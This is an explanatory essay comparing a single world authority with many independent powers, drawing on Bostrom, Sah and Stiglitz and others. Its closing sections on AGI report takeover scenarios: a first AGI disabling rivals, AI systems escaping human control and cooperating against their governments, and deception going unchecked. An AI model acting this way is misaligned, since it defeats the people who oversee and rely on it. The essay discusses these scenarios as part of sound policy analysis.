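Even if no tyrant took over, people under a world government would lose the option of leaving. The legal scholar Ilya Somin, who favours free trade and open borders, gave this as a main reason to oppose world government in an essay for the Cato Institute. One vote almost never decides an election, so most voters have little reason to learn much about policy. But a family that moves to another country changes the government it lives under, so it has good reason to learn about that government first. Somin called this "foot voting". It also makes governments compete for workers and investment.

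Somin conceded that a world government might allow more foot voting than there is now by removing national barriers to migration. This is a large concession, because most people who would like to leave a badly run country today can't get permission to live in a better one. Under a world federation with open internal borders, someone could move out of a corrupt province, but moving would not help if the federal government itself was corrupt. Somin also doubted that a federation would stay loose, since central governments in the United States, Canada and Australia have tended to gain power over time, especially in crises.

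A small risk each year adds up. If a democratic world government had a 1% chance of turning into a dictatorship each year, the chance that it would do so within a century would be about 63%. (Somin's essay gives 37%, which is the chance that it would remain democratic.)

Many democracies have fallen and later recovered, so the chance of recovery matters as much as the chance of failure. Let a be the chance each year that a democracy becomes a dictatorship, and b the chance each year that a dictatorship becomes a democracy. In the long run the changes in each direction balance, so

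Share of time under dictatorship = a / (a + b)

If a country's chance of becoming a dictatorship in a given period (a) is 1% and a dictatorship's chance of ending (b) is 3%, the country spends a/(a + b), or 25%, of the time under dictatorship. Suppose a world government has the same a, but b falls to 0.1% without foreign examples, refuges and pressure. The share rises to 91%. To bring it back to 25%, the world government would have to become a dictatorship only a thirtieth as often. These numbers are invented, but the formula holds for any others. If centralization makes recovery less likely by some factor, it has to make failure less likely by the same factor to keep the share from rising.

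Supporters of world government could reply that it might reduce a. Many democracies fell because of a war, an invasion or a foreign-backed coup, and a united world would have no foreign enemies. A would-be dictator would also lose the excuse that the nation is in danger from abroad. It is hard to say how much a would fall, since plenty of rulers have used enemies at home as their excuse.

### Europe and China

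The end of Ming China's ocean voyages is a famous test of these arguments. Between 1405 and 1433 the Ming emperors sent the admiral Zheng He on seven voyages across the Indian Ocean, some with about 27,000 men, and his ships reached East Africa. Then the court stopped the expeditions, and no Chinese ruler sent another. In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), Jared Diamond argued that one decision could end the voyages for the whole of China because China was united. Europe was divided, so after Portugal's king rejected his plan, Christopher Columbus could take it to the Spanish monarchs, who also rejected it at first but agreed in 1492.

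Books could cross borders as well. The Inquisition condemned Galileo in 1633 and forbade him to publish, but a printer in the Dutch city of Leiden brought out his last great work five years later. If the Inquisition had governed all of Europe, he would have needed another way to publish it.

The Chinese decision did not close off the sea as completely as the story implies. Private merchants kept sailing to South-East Asia, often illegally, and in 1567 the court legalized much of this trade. The central government partly corrected its own policy, but took more than a century to do so. Stopping the voyages was also not obviously a mistake at the time, because they were expensive and the Mongols were a serious threat on the northern border, where they captured an emperor in 1449.

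A later account illustrates how a central authority can lose the ability to reverse a decision. When someone at court proposed new voyages in the 1470s, an official reportedly hid or burned the records of earlier ones because he thought the voyages had wasted money and lives. Historians aren't sure this happened. A singleton that wanted to be able to return to abandoned options would need archives that its own officials couldn't destroy, and people who still knew how to use them.

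Columbus is an awkward example of the benefits of having many decision-makers. He thought Asia was only a few thousand kilometres west of Spain, and the experts who advised against his plan were right that it was much further. Because Europe was divided, he could keep seeking a sponsor for a bad plan until he found one, and he survived because he reached a continent unknown to him before he reached Asia. Spain gained enormously, but for the people of the Americas the voyage led to conquest and to epidemics that killed a large part of the population. Whether this counts in favour of having many decision-makers depends on whose resilience is in question.

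Europe's division also led to destructive wars. The Thirty Years' War of 1618–1648 killed perhaps a fifth of the people in the German lands, and possibly more. China was unified, but its Taiping civil war of 1850–1864 still killed at least 20 million people. *Unified China and Divided Europe* (2018), by the economists Chiu Yu Ko, Mark Koyama and Tuan-Hwee Sng, argues that central rule gave China lower taxes and faster population growth in peacetime, but left it more exposed to occasional severe losses of population. The paper finds the historical evidence consistent with this. This roughly matches the example of the ten regions, where unification brought more good centuries and a greater risk of losing everything at once.

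The comparison is weak evidence because people chose the two cases after they knew how things had turned out. India and South-East Asia were also often divided among competing states, but did not industrialize first. Europe had been divided for about a thousand years before it overtook China. Under the Song dynasty, from 960 to 1279, China led the world in printing, gunpowder and iron-making. The Song had powerful rivals to the north, and defenders of division could credit that rivalry for its success. But nearly every state has had a rival somewhere, so by that standard almost any success could count in their favour. Europe and China also differed in coal, colonies and geography, and two cases are too few to separate the effects of these differences from those of political division.

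Europe was politically divided, but its scholars wrote to one another in Latin and read the same books, so a discovery in Padua could reach London within months. The historian Joel Mokyr argued that this combination mattered because rivalry among rulers made ideas hard to suppress and a shared community of scholars helped people spread and test them. If he is right, Europe's experience favours having many independent authorities that stay in close contact.

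The narrower claim that survives is that where there are several courts, a refusal from one need not be final, whether or not the plan is good. Competition can also protect practices that nearly everyone would be better off without. MacAskill, in a passage Hanson quoted, warned that faster economic growth "does not imply that society is morally superior". When campaigners in Britain tried to end the Atlantic slave trade in the 1790s, its defenders argued that France and other rivals would take over the business. Parliament banned the trade anyway in 1807, but Britain then spent decades using its diplomats and navy to force or pay other countries to give it up.

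## Dangers that grow with the number of deciders

In a world of many independent states, a harmful practice can continue for as long as one of them wants it to. Parliament banned the British slave trade in 1807, for example, but could not ban other countries' trade. Some disasters can result from a single failure by one state or laboratory. If merging minds or centralizing decisions prevents such disasters, the benefit might outweigh the lost redundancy, in which case premise 4 would be false.

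In the example of the ten regions, civilization was lost only if all ten failed, so every extra region made it safer. A dangerous pathogen has the opposite effect. Suppose that each of n laboratories has probability q of starting a pandemic over some period, independently of the others. The chance that none of them does so is (1 − q)ⁿ, so

Chance of at least one pandemic = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 1%, the risk is 1% with one laboratory, 9.6% with ten and about 63% with a hundred. To bring the risk from a hundred laboratories down to 1%, each would have to become about a hundred times as safe.

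Here, correlation between deciders lowers the risk. Suppose copies of one mind direct all hundred laboratories, and that mind has a 1% chance of approving a fatal experiment. Either all the directors would approve it or none would, so the chance of a pandemic is back to 1%. If the directors were copies of ten different minds, the chance would be 9.6%.

As with the ten regions, correlation doesn't change the average number of bad approvals, which here is one. It only makes the bad approvals happen together, on rare occasions. This helps greatly if the first release does as much damage as any number of releases could. If each release would kill a different million people, correlation wouldn't change the average number of deaths.

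Copies of a mind that share the same judgement can still have separate accidents. A hundred copies may agree on every safety rule, but one may still drop a test tube when the others don't. For accidents like this, the number of laboratories matters more than the number of minds directing them, so a world government running a hundred laboratories would face much the same risk as a hundred governments with one each. A single ruler isn't safe either, because even a small yearly chance of starting a catastrophic war adds up over time, as does the yearly risk of dictatorship under a world government.

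### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859 many landowners in Australia could have released wild rabbits, and nearly all chose not to. Thomas Austin, a grazier, imported a dozen or two from England because he thought a few could do little harm and would provide some hunting. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, used this case to illustrate a general problem. When several people can each take a step alone, the one with the most favorable view of it decides for everyone. The more people there are, the more likely one of them is to badly overestimate its value. They called this the unilateralist's curse, after the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

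In their model, N people want to act only if an action would benefit everyone, and each estimates its value as the true value, V, plus a random error. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and V is −1, so the action is harmful. Each person then has a 16% chance of thinking it beneficial. If each acts on their own estimate, the chance that somebody takes the action is about 50% with four people, 58% with five and 97% with twenty.

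In the model, the most optimistic person decides, and that person's error grows with the size of the group, even though nobody is selfish or has biased estimates. The people might even be excellent judges as a group, but Condorcet's theorem doesn't apply here because it is about majority decisions.

The curse also works in reverse when any one decider can block a good step. If a treaty needs all 193 members of the United Nations to ratify it, and each is independently 99% likely to do so, the chance that it takes effect is only 14%. Bostrom and colleagues cite the vetoes of the Security Council's five permanent members as an example, although some of those vetoes reflect national interests more than honest disagreement about the common good.

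To counter the curse, they proposed a "principle of conformity", under which people become less willing to act or block alone. People can follow it by sharing their evidence before deciding. If that is impossible or dangerous, each person can reason that their own decision matters only if everyone else has decided against acting, which is a sign that acting is a mistake. Or people can keep their own opinions but let the group decide what to do. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until participants at a conference at Asilomar agreed on safety guidelines the next year.

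In the model, a majority vote among the five people reduces the chance that they approve the harmful action from 58% to 3%, and they would still approve an equally beneficial one 97% of the time. If one of them decided for the group, the chance of approving the harmful action would be 16%, so the vote is also much safer than a single decider, provided that the errors are independent. The curse is therefore a better argument against letting people act alone than against having many people judge separately.

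The curse may also be weaker than the basic model implies. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers what happens if everyone takes into account that others are judging the same question. Suppose 15 scientists each have a 75% chance of judging correctly whether publishing a paper would do harm. If each publishes whenever it seems safe, a harmful paper comes out 99% of the time. A fully rational scientist who thought the paper safe would publish it with a probability of only about 15%. A harmful paper would then come out about 43% of the time, but a good one would go unpublished 18% of the time. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time, whether the paper was harmful or good.

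The main objection to deferring is that it can stop good actions too. Bostrom and colleagues raised this objection using the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought leaking them would be wrong, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret. Bostrom and colleagues replied that people may be more likely to remember lone actors who turned out to be right than those who did harm. They also suggested that scholars used to be too deferential for other reasons, so the curse may have pushed them closer to the right amount of independence.

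*The Unilateralist’s Curse Is Mostly Good*, also on LessWrong, takes the objection further, arguing that pressure to conform is still strong because dissenters risk lawsuits, prison or the loss of funding. It also argues that a general rule of deference would slow progress almost everywhere. One of its examples is Ignaz Semmelweis, who had doctors in Vienna wash their hands in the 1840s, long before most of the profession accepted the idea.

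Acting alone is much easier to defend when other people can undo the action. Semmelweis and Austin both acted on a minority view, but the hospital could have stopped hand-washing the next day if it had been useless, while nobody could recapture all the rabbits Austin released.

Existing institutions limit many lone actions. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, thought it very unlikely that a single city would start changing the world's climate against everyone else's wishes, because states have long experience of negotiating over such matters. A researcher who finds a promising drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later testing is meant to find the dangers. Armstrong thought the curse mattered most where society lacks such protection: in rare but extreme disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies. He considered future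 AI an example of all three.

A merged mind would avoid the unilateralist's curse, since no member could act alone. But it would also have no whistleblowers like Daniel Ellsberg, because a member who discovered that the merged mind was doing something terrible would have nobody outside to tell.

### One approval or two

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Sah and Stiglitz compared two ways of organizing fallible people who decide which projects go ahead. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval at every level. In a polyarchy, one person's approval is enough, so a project that one person rejects can still find support from another, as Columbus's voyage did.

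Suppose each evaluator approves 80% of good projects and 20% of bad ones, and that evaluators make mistakes independently. If two evaluators must both approve, a good project passes 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and a bad one 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If either can approve, a project fails only when both reject it, so a good one passes 96% of the time (1 − 0.2²) and a bad one 36% of the time (1 − 0.8²).

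The last two columns of the table show the total result for 100 projects, half of them good. Each good project gains 1, and each bad one loses either 1 or 10.

| Who must approve | Good projects approved | Bad projects approved | Result if a bad project loses 1 | Result if a bad project loses 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single evaluator | 80% | 20% | +30 | −60 |
| Both of two (hierarchy) | 64% | 4% | +30 | +12 |
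| Either of two (polyarchy) | 96% | 36% | +30 | −132 |
| Any two of three (committee) | 89.6% | 10.4% | +40 | −7 |

When accepting a bad project does as much harm as rejecting a good one, the hierarchy and the polyarchy do equally well. When accepting a bad project does much more harm, only the hierarchy yields a net gain. A polyarchy is best when most projects are good and failures do little harm, as with new restaurants.

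For many dangerous technologies, the world today has many independent deciders. If one country forbids an experiment, a scientist may be able to do it in another. This gives both good and disastrous ideas more chances to be tried.

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, added committees to the comparison and studied how much agreement they should require. *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, a later note by other economists, found that a pure hierarchy or a pure polyarchy is usually less than ideal. The committee in the table does better than either when mistakes in both directions are equally harmful, though it also requires paying a third evaluator.

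The hierarchy is safe because its two evaluators judge separately. If the second is a copy of the first, or approves whatever the first approves, bad projects again pass 20% of the time. Merging the two into one mind would have the same effect unless that mind judged better. Someone worried about dangerous experiments therefore has reason to require more approvals from people who think differently, which is nearly the opposite of merging their minds.

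Stanislav Petrov's case fits this pattern, although the LessWrong post lists him among the unilateralists. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and told his superiors so. He prevented harm by withholding approval, which he could do only because the system put human judgement between the computers and the commanders.

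Centralization also has a drawback over time. In *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems* (1986), Sah and Stiglitz found that the quality of managers varies more in a centralized system. A capable person at the top does a great deal of good by choosing capable managers, but an incapable leader can fill the whole system with bad managers.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

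Physicists discovered in the 1930s and 1940s that an atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagined that they had instead discovered a way to make one from glass, metal and a battery. Governments might close physics departments and ban glass, but people would still learn the method. Even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, cities would soon become uninhabitable.

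Bostrom compared inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People can't put a ball back, and they can't rule out that the urn holds a black one.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, no one can reliably make states cooperate, and people have a wide range of motives, including a few who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. He defined devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world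 output lasting over a decade. He left open whether the hypothesis is true, but thought it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

He distinguished four kinds of vulnerability.

| What goes wrong | Imagined example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals can easily cause mass destruction (type 1) | A nuclear bomb made from household materials | Extremely effective policing in every state |
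| Powerful states gain by attacking (type 2a) | A nuclear first strike that the victim can't answer | Strong global governance |
| Many small harms add up (type 2b) | Warming of 15–20 °C instead of about 3 °C | Strong global governance, sometimes with better policing |
| A technology has a hidden danger (type 0) | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution, if others don't rush ahead |

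Unity does least to prevent hidden dangers. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to release the energy of about 6 million tons of TNT, but it released 15 million. They had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the explosion. A world government with the same scientists would have made the same mistake.

A single decider might face less pressure to take known risks. Before the first atomic test, scientists checked whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and concluded that it could not. Bostrom asked what they would have done if the calculations had left a 1% chance that ten more years of study could have resolved. He thought they might have gone ahead anyway, for fear that Germany would get the bomb first.

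Preventing individuals from causing mass destruction would require the most intrusive measures. Bostrom described a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Computers examine the recordings and pass anything suspicious to human officers. At $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1% of world output.

Such a system would have to be extremely reliable. One person in a million is about 8,000 people worldwide. If each of them tried once to release a pathogen that could kill billions, police who stopped 99.9% of the attempts would miss about eight. To reduce the chance of any release to 1%, they could miss no more than about one attempt in 800,000. Bostrom therefore thought that changing people's motives would help little against this kind of danger. He estimated that halving the number of would-be destroyers might cut the risk by only 5% or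 10%.

Merging minds would change these numbers, but a world government by itself would not, because eight billion people would still be able to act. In a community whose members share all their memories, nobody could plan an attack in secret, and if all of humanity merged, there would be only one possible attacker. This may be the best argument for merging, although if that one mind chose to do something catastrophic, nobody would be left to stop it.

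Bostrom acknowledged that a world government would be a "single point of failure", and that surveillance could help despots and make people timid. He also noted that stronger control at home has sometimes made wars between states worse. He did not judge whether the benefits outweigh these dangers. He argued that the possibility of a black ball is an extra reason for stronger policing and global governance, and that it may be too late to build them once the danger is plain.

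In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2023) took the hypothesis seriously but pointed out that nobody can test it in the usual way, because it concerns every technology people might ever invent. He contrasted it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", under which such near-inevitable ruin is extremely unlikely even without stronger controls. A technology's danger also depends on what else exists. For example, fire threatens a city much less once the city has fire-resistant materials and a fire brigade.

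Nielsen also described how a world might be vulnerable without anyone suspecting it. Imagine a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, so once they learned enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a strong spark, one of them might be able to set the whole surface alight. Nielsen had checked the chemistry only roughly, but the example still weakens the argument that people would have noticed by now if disaster were so easy to cause.

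Other critics have worried that trying to control this danger could make it worse. Milan Ćirković argued in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that totalitarian rule creates some of the people who want to destroy civilization. He named the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel is weak evidence for how often this happens, but even a modest effect would matter. If harsh surveillance made would-be destroyers ten times as common, the police would have to become ten times as reliable to keep the risk the same. Ćirković proposed mapping possible technologies in advance, so that people could find and avoid the most dangerous ones without watching everyone.

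In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) asked who would decide what counts as a threat to humanity. They warned that a "global security elite" could present its own interests as everyone's and use the emergency to extend the existing hierarchy among states. Black balls may still exist, but those who would run the Panopticon also belong on the list of dangers, especially since a bad world government would be so hard to remove.

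Nielsen thought it worth asking whether people could design surveillance that protects liberty. Most past systems had little outside oversight and no competition, so he saw plenty of room for improvement. Even if he is right, the hypothesis supports only a narrow kind of central power. Bostrom wrote that it favours being able to suppress acts that nearly everyone strongly opposes and to settle disputes between states that would be devastating if left unresolved. A world authority could do both and leave schools, medicine and most research to others.

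### Races that nobody can safely leave

In his earlier paper on singletons, Bostrom listed several problems that a world with many top-level powers might never solve. Arms races, the most familiar, are expensive even if no war follows, and a state that stops first may put itself at the mercy of the others. By 1986 the United States and the Soviet Union had about 70,000 nuclear warheads between them, although both sides understood the danger. A singleton could also stop one state or small group from using a new technology to seize most of the world's resources, though that state or group might instead use the technology to become the singleton.

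He also feared a race to colonize space. Suppose two expeditions reach the same star system. One saves most of the fuel and metal for later generations, while the other uses everything to build the fastest possible ships. The second expedition's descendants will reach the next stars first and probably make the same choice there. After many such steps, the colonizers at the frontier would be those who had been most willing to use up resources. Robin Hanson developed a model in which this happens unless a singleton prevents it.

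Bostrom worried most that competition might gradually remove what makes life worth living. In his paper *The Future of Human Evolution*, he described two ways this could happen once people can run minds as software. In one, minds hand over more and more of their thinking to specialized programs because the programs do it better. If consciousness gives no advantage, this could end in a rich and technically brilliant society in which nobody is conscious. In the other, minds remain conscious but lose humour, love, play and anything else that takes time away from work.

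A small economic advantage would be enough for minds that never take holidays to replace almost all those that do. Suppose there is computing power for a fixed number of minds, and half of them take holidays. Each year, those that never take holidays earn enough to make ten copies of themselves for every nine that the others can afford. After 50 years, only about one mind in 200 would still take holidays, even if every mind had preferred a world with holidays.

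In a passage from *Superintelligence*, reprinted on a blog as *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, Bostrom warned against assuming that the working minds would feel as a human would after losing all free time. They might enjoy their work, but competition would favour enjoyment only if it made them more productive.

Something similar may have happened already. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His example is the spread of farming. Early farmers ate worse and were ill more often than hunter-gatherers, but a given area of farmland could support more people, so farming societies tended to win fights over land. Hunter-gatherers had to move, die or start farming.

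Assadi acknowledged that modern countries often keep practices that seem to put them at a disadvantage. Many restrict nuclear power more than fossil fuels, for example, although nuclear power is generally safer. He suspected that countries might be free to keep such practices only temporarily. Technology now changes so fast that a better practice has little time to displace the others. If progress slowed, competition would have more time to eliminate the worse ones.

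A singleton could counter these pressures by changing what competition rewards. It might tax minds that never rest, or limit how many copies anyone could make. But it would first need to value the things that competition threatens, because a singleton devoted to output might deliberately produce the same joyless world.

### What treaties and inspections can do

States can sometimes solve these problems without any authority above them. Under a treaty signed in 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, and each sent inspectors to the other's bases. The world's stock of nuclear warheads has since fallen by more than four-fifths. Bostrom considered this progress limited, and the remaining warheads could still kill hundreds of millions of people. The treaty collapsed in 2019 after each side accused the other of breaking it, and no court could force them to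 comply.

Inspection works best when the parties are few, they need large and visible equipment, and cheating gains a party little before the others can respond. Nuclear missiles meet these conditions fairly well. Missile submarines also helped, because they are so hard to find that neither side could hope to destroy them all in a surprise attack. Assadi counted such defensive advantages, along with strong agreements among many states, as alternatives to a world government. A weapon that could win a war within an hour of its discovery would be much harder to control by treaty.

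Treaties can also deal with harms that build up slowly from many sources, if alternatives to whatever causes the harm are cheap. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, states phased out nearly all use of the gases that were destroying the ozone layer. Industry found substitutes, and the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned gas were rising. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. Countries have made much less progress on carbon dioxide, because replacing fossil fuels costs more and every country benefits from cuts made by the others.

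Biological weapons are a harder case because a small laboratory is easy to hide and much of its equipment has ordinary medical uses. In the 1970s the Soviet Union joined the treaty banning them, then ran a huge secret weapons programme for almost two decades. Treaties also do not bind groups such as Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that tried to obtain biological and nuclear weapons in the 1990s. Every state would have to police its own territory well, because one careless state could let an attack through.

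A world authority would have to police those same territories, with local officers who might be just as careless or corrupt. But it could overrule a government that refused to act. States can achieve part of this benefit by controlling the few companies that make the necessary materials. Bostrom suggested that a small number of closely monitored firms could make DNA to order, so customers wouldn't need their own machines. This would centralize DNA synthesis but leave thousands of laboratories free to decide what to study.

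Better ways to verify promises, such as reliable lie detection or Shulman's hypothetical joint inspection teams of copied minds, could make more treaties possible and a singleton less necessary. But both technologies might also help a government watch its own people, which could make a singleton easier to create.

Trying to create a singleton could itself be dangerous. If one nation tried to impose one by force, others might fight back, and the attempt could cause the war it was meant to prevent. A treaty that removes half the danger may therefore be better than a world government that would remove all of it but has to be established by conquest.

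Treaties seem least likely to work against evolutionary competition, because they would have to last as long as the competition did, and a few defectors could eventually outnumber everyone else. Slow change does leave time to respond. In the example of the minds that take holidays, their share would still be about 37% after five years, and they could use their numbers to protect themselves if they had noticed the trend. In space there may be no second chance, because a complaint about a broken promise would take over four years to reach even the nearest star, and a ship sent to enforce the promise would take longer. A treaty or a singleton would therefore have to set any rules for using up other star systems before the first ships left.

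## One centre, many centres and arrangements in between

Adding a centre can help a civilization recover from disaster, but it can also create a new source of disaster. A second region can rebuild after the first collapses, while a second laboratory can start a pandemic that the first would have avoided. A new centre of power often has both effects, because a country that can survive alone can usually also build weapons alone. A simple formula with invented numbers illustrates the trade-off.

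Suppose the world has n independent centres of power. Over a century, each has probability p of collapsing or falling under a ruinous government, and civilization ends this way only if every centre fails. Each also has probability q of causing a disaster that destroys everyone. Then

Total risk ≈ pⁿ + 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

As n grows, the first term shrinks and the rest of the sum increases. The sum is exact if no centre can fail in both ways, and slightly too high if the two kinds of failure are independent. In the table, p is 10%.

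| Centres | Total risk if q = 0.1% | Total risk if q = 2% | Total risk if q = 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1% | 12.0% | 22.0% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 5.0% | 23.6% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 6.0% | 32.0% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 18.3% | 72.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 86.7% | Almost 100% |

If q is 0.1%, three centres are safest, and a hundred are almost as dangerous as one. If q is 2%, two centres are safest, and if q is above 10%, one is. Adding a second centre lowers the first kind of risk by p − p² and raises the second by q − q², so when both probabilities are below one half, it helps only if q is smaller than p.

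Engineers face the same problem with switches wired side by side. Current fails to flow only if every switch sticks open, but a single switch stuck closed keeps it flowing. *Optimisation of parallel systems subject to two modes of failure* (1993) gives a procedure for finding the best number of parts in such a system. An engineer can measure the probability of each kind of failure by testing thousands of switches, but p and q for a civilization are guesses.

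### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out war between centres. Two centres make one pair that could fight, three make three pairs, and ten make 45. If each pair had a 1% chance of a war that destroyed everyone, and q were 0.1%, the best number of centres would drop from three to two, with a total risk of about 2.2%. Wars also spread. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) compares a world of many AI systems to a security dilemma in which one aggressive actor can draw everyone into a conflict, even if most prefer peace.

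Shared causes of failure reduce the benefit of extra centres. Suppose half of each centre's 10% risk comes from something that would ruin them all at once. Three centres would still be the best number when q is 0.1%, but the total risk would be 5.3%, compared with 0.4% if the centres failed independently.

The formula also treats all centres as equally strong. In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2026) distinguished being "more powerful than anybody" from being "more powerful than everybody". If the strongest of ten centres could beat the other nine together, the world would be close to having one centre, whereas there would still be ten if it could beat any one of the others but not an alliance of them.

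The values of p and q would also change with n. A world government might be more likely to decay or turn tyrannical because its people would have no neighbours to copy or flee to. Rival governments, however, might take more risks to keep up with each other.

The formula does help explain why someone might favour a few centres rather than one or many. The LessWrong post *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* suggests that people could survive superintelligent AIs under human control if there were only a handful, run by a few governments.

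### Which outcome is likelier

Bostrom's "singleton hypothesis" is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He thought this more likely true than not, though whether it will happen is a separate question from whether it should. He pointed to a long trend from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international organizations. Better surveillance might continue the trend, while wider use of encryption might hinder some kinds of singleton. The trend could also stop at three or four large blocs.

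Millidge gave reasons to expect many AIs rather than one. Extra intelligence may bring diminishing returns, and energy spent on one ability can't be spent on another, which favours specialists. A very successful strategy also gives everyone else a reason to find a counter to it. Plankton, for example, compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same over vast areas, but no single "uber-plankton" has replaced all the others.

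However, Millidge thought AIs might escape the main limit on the size of empires. A pharaoh who wanted to conquer distant land had to send a general, who might seize power for himself. An AI could send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it. He also suspected that a singleton, once formed, would never end, so the chance that one exists would keep growing. If a divided world had a 1% chance each century of becoming a permanent singleton, the chance that one had formed would pass 50% after about 6,900 years.

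Markets may favour variety longer than military competition does. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests that specialized models may remain slightly cheaper for particular jobs even if the leading general models become much cheaper. Progress might then consist largely of better ways to combine many different agents.

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein modelled the military side as a race between attack and defence. The first AGI tries to disable its rival, and succeeds if its attack takes less time than the rival's lag plus the time the rival needs to prepare a defence. Suppose an attack takes 30 days, the rival is 15 days behind, and a defence takes three days. The rival is ready on day 18, so both survive. If an attack takes six days and the rival is 60 days behind, only the first AGI survives. The two philosophers argued provisionally that defence may take longer than attack,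 at least in cyber warfare, and that the lag may also be longer than an attack. Either alone would leave a single AGI, although they thought several would be safer for people.

Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, noted that the leading AI companies had been within a few months of one another. If AI greatly accelerates AI research, a lead of a few months could become a vast difference in ability. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) warns that the first AGI project could then become a world government without anyone planning it. A private company seems least likely to do so, because its government can watch it and take control. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the United States might be able to force development into a single government project under the Defense Production Act, which lets it compel companies to accept defence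 contracts.

### The case for several powers

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new AGI has a 10% chance of being aligned, meaning that its values match humanity's. A single superintelligence would then have a 10% chance of being aligned. In a large population of AGIs, about 10% would be aligned, and they could defend people's interests or form alliances, as small countries do.

This argument depends on how many aligned AIs people need. If there are ten AIs, each independently aligned or not, and one aligned AI is enough, people have a 65% chance of being safe. If they need a majority, the chance is about one in 7,000, far worse than with a single AI. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also accepted that people might die as bystanders in a long conflict between AIs, and that frequent conflict could make a single AI the safer option.

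The AIs may not be independent either. Cotra expected rival armies to use systems trained in broadly similar ways. If training made both systems tend to escape human control, they might cooperate against both governments, even if their final aims differed. Having two armies would then give people little protection.

*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, another post on LessWrong, lists several dangers of putting one organization in charge. The organization would be an attractive target for attack and extortion. People would fight to control it, and the most ruthless might win. It would probably also have fewer people checking its AI for signs of deception than a whole industry would. The post acknowledges that many independent AIs could spread dangerous weapons, attempt takeovers or get stuck in competition that harms everyone, but concludes that a world of several powers might still be the lesser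 evil.

Trying to gain a monopoly on superintelligence is also dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) criticizes a plan for the United States to develop superintelligence first to protect the free world. Such a monopoly could help a dictator at home, and the plan seems to assume that China would not start a preventive war.

Defenders of several powers can also argue that the dangers of concentrated power are well documented, while a runaway AI is still mostly a thought experiment. This is a reasonable argument for demanding strong evidence before giving anyone a monopoly, but it is weaker as a prediction. For most of history no individual could have killed billions of people, so the past success of divided societies does not show that q will remain small.

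*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that if a single AI's values are slightly wrong, or conditions change beyond those it was trained for, nothing else can check it. But the paper also says that "decentralization alone guarantees nothing". Millidge listed some other things cooperation needs, including roughly equal power, gains from trade, and a memory of who has cheated.

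### The case for one leading project

AI developers with a close rival may skip safety tests for fear of losing the race. A single project with a long lead could instead stop for months if its models behaved strangely. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) therefore proposes a temporary monopoly run by a coalition of democracies, which would ban the most advanced AI training outside the project.

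The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to make most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. The proposal suggests nine founders, so the United States would need the support of at least five others. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model and have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. The arrangement would be replaced within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

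These rules make it harder for one government to take over, but a takeover would still be possible because half the computing power would be in the United States and a data centre might need the complete model to run it. If any founder could use the switches alone, the switches would also create a unilateralist's curse, though usually a mild one. If each founder had a 1% chance of shutting the project down by mistake each year, a mistaken shutdown would happen in about 9% of years. That risk might be worth accepting to be able to stop a dangerous AI.

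The plan divides control over the AI much more than it diversifies the AI itself. Nine governments would share one project's models, so a flaw that its testers missed could affect all of them.

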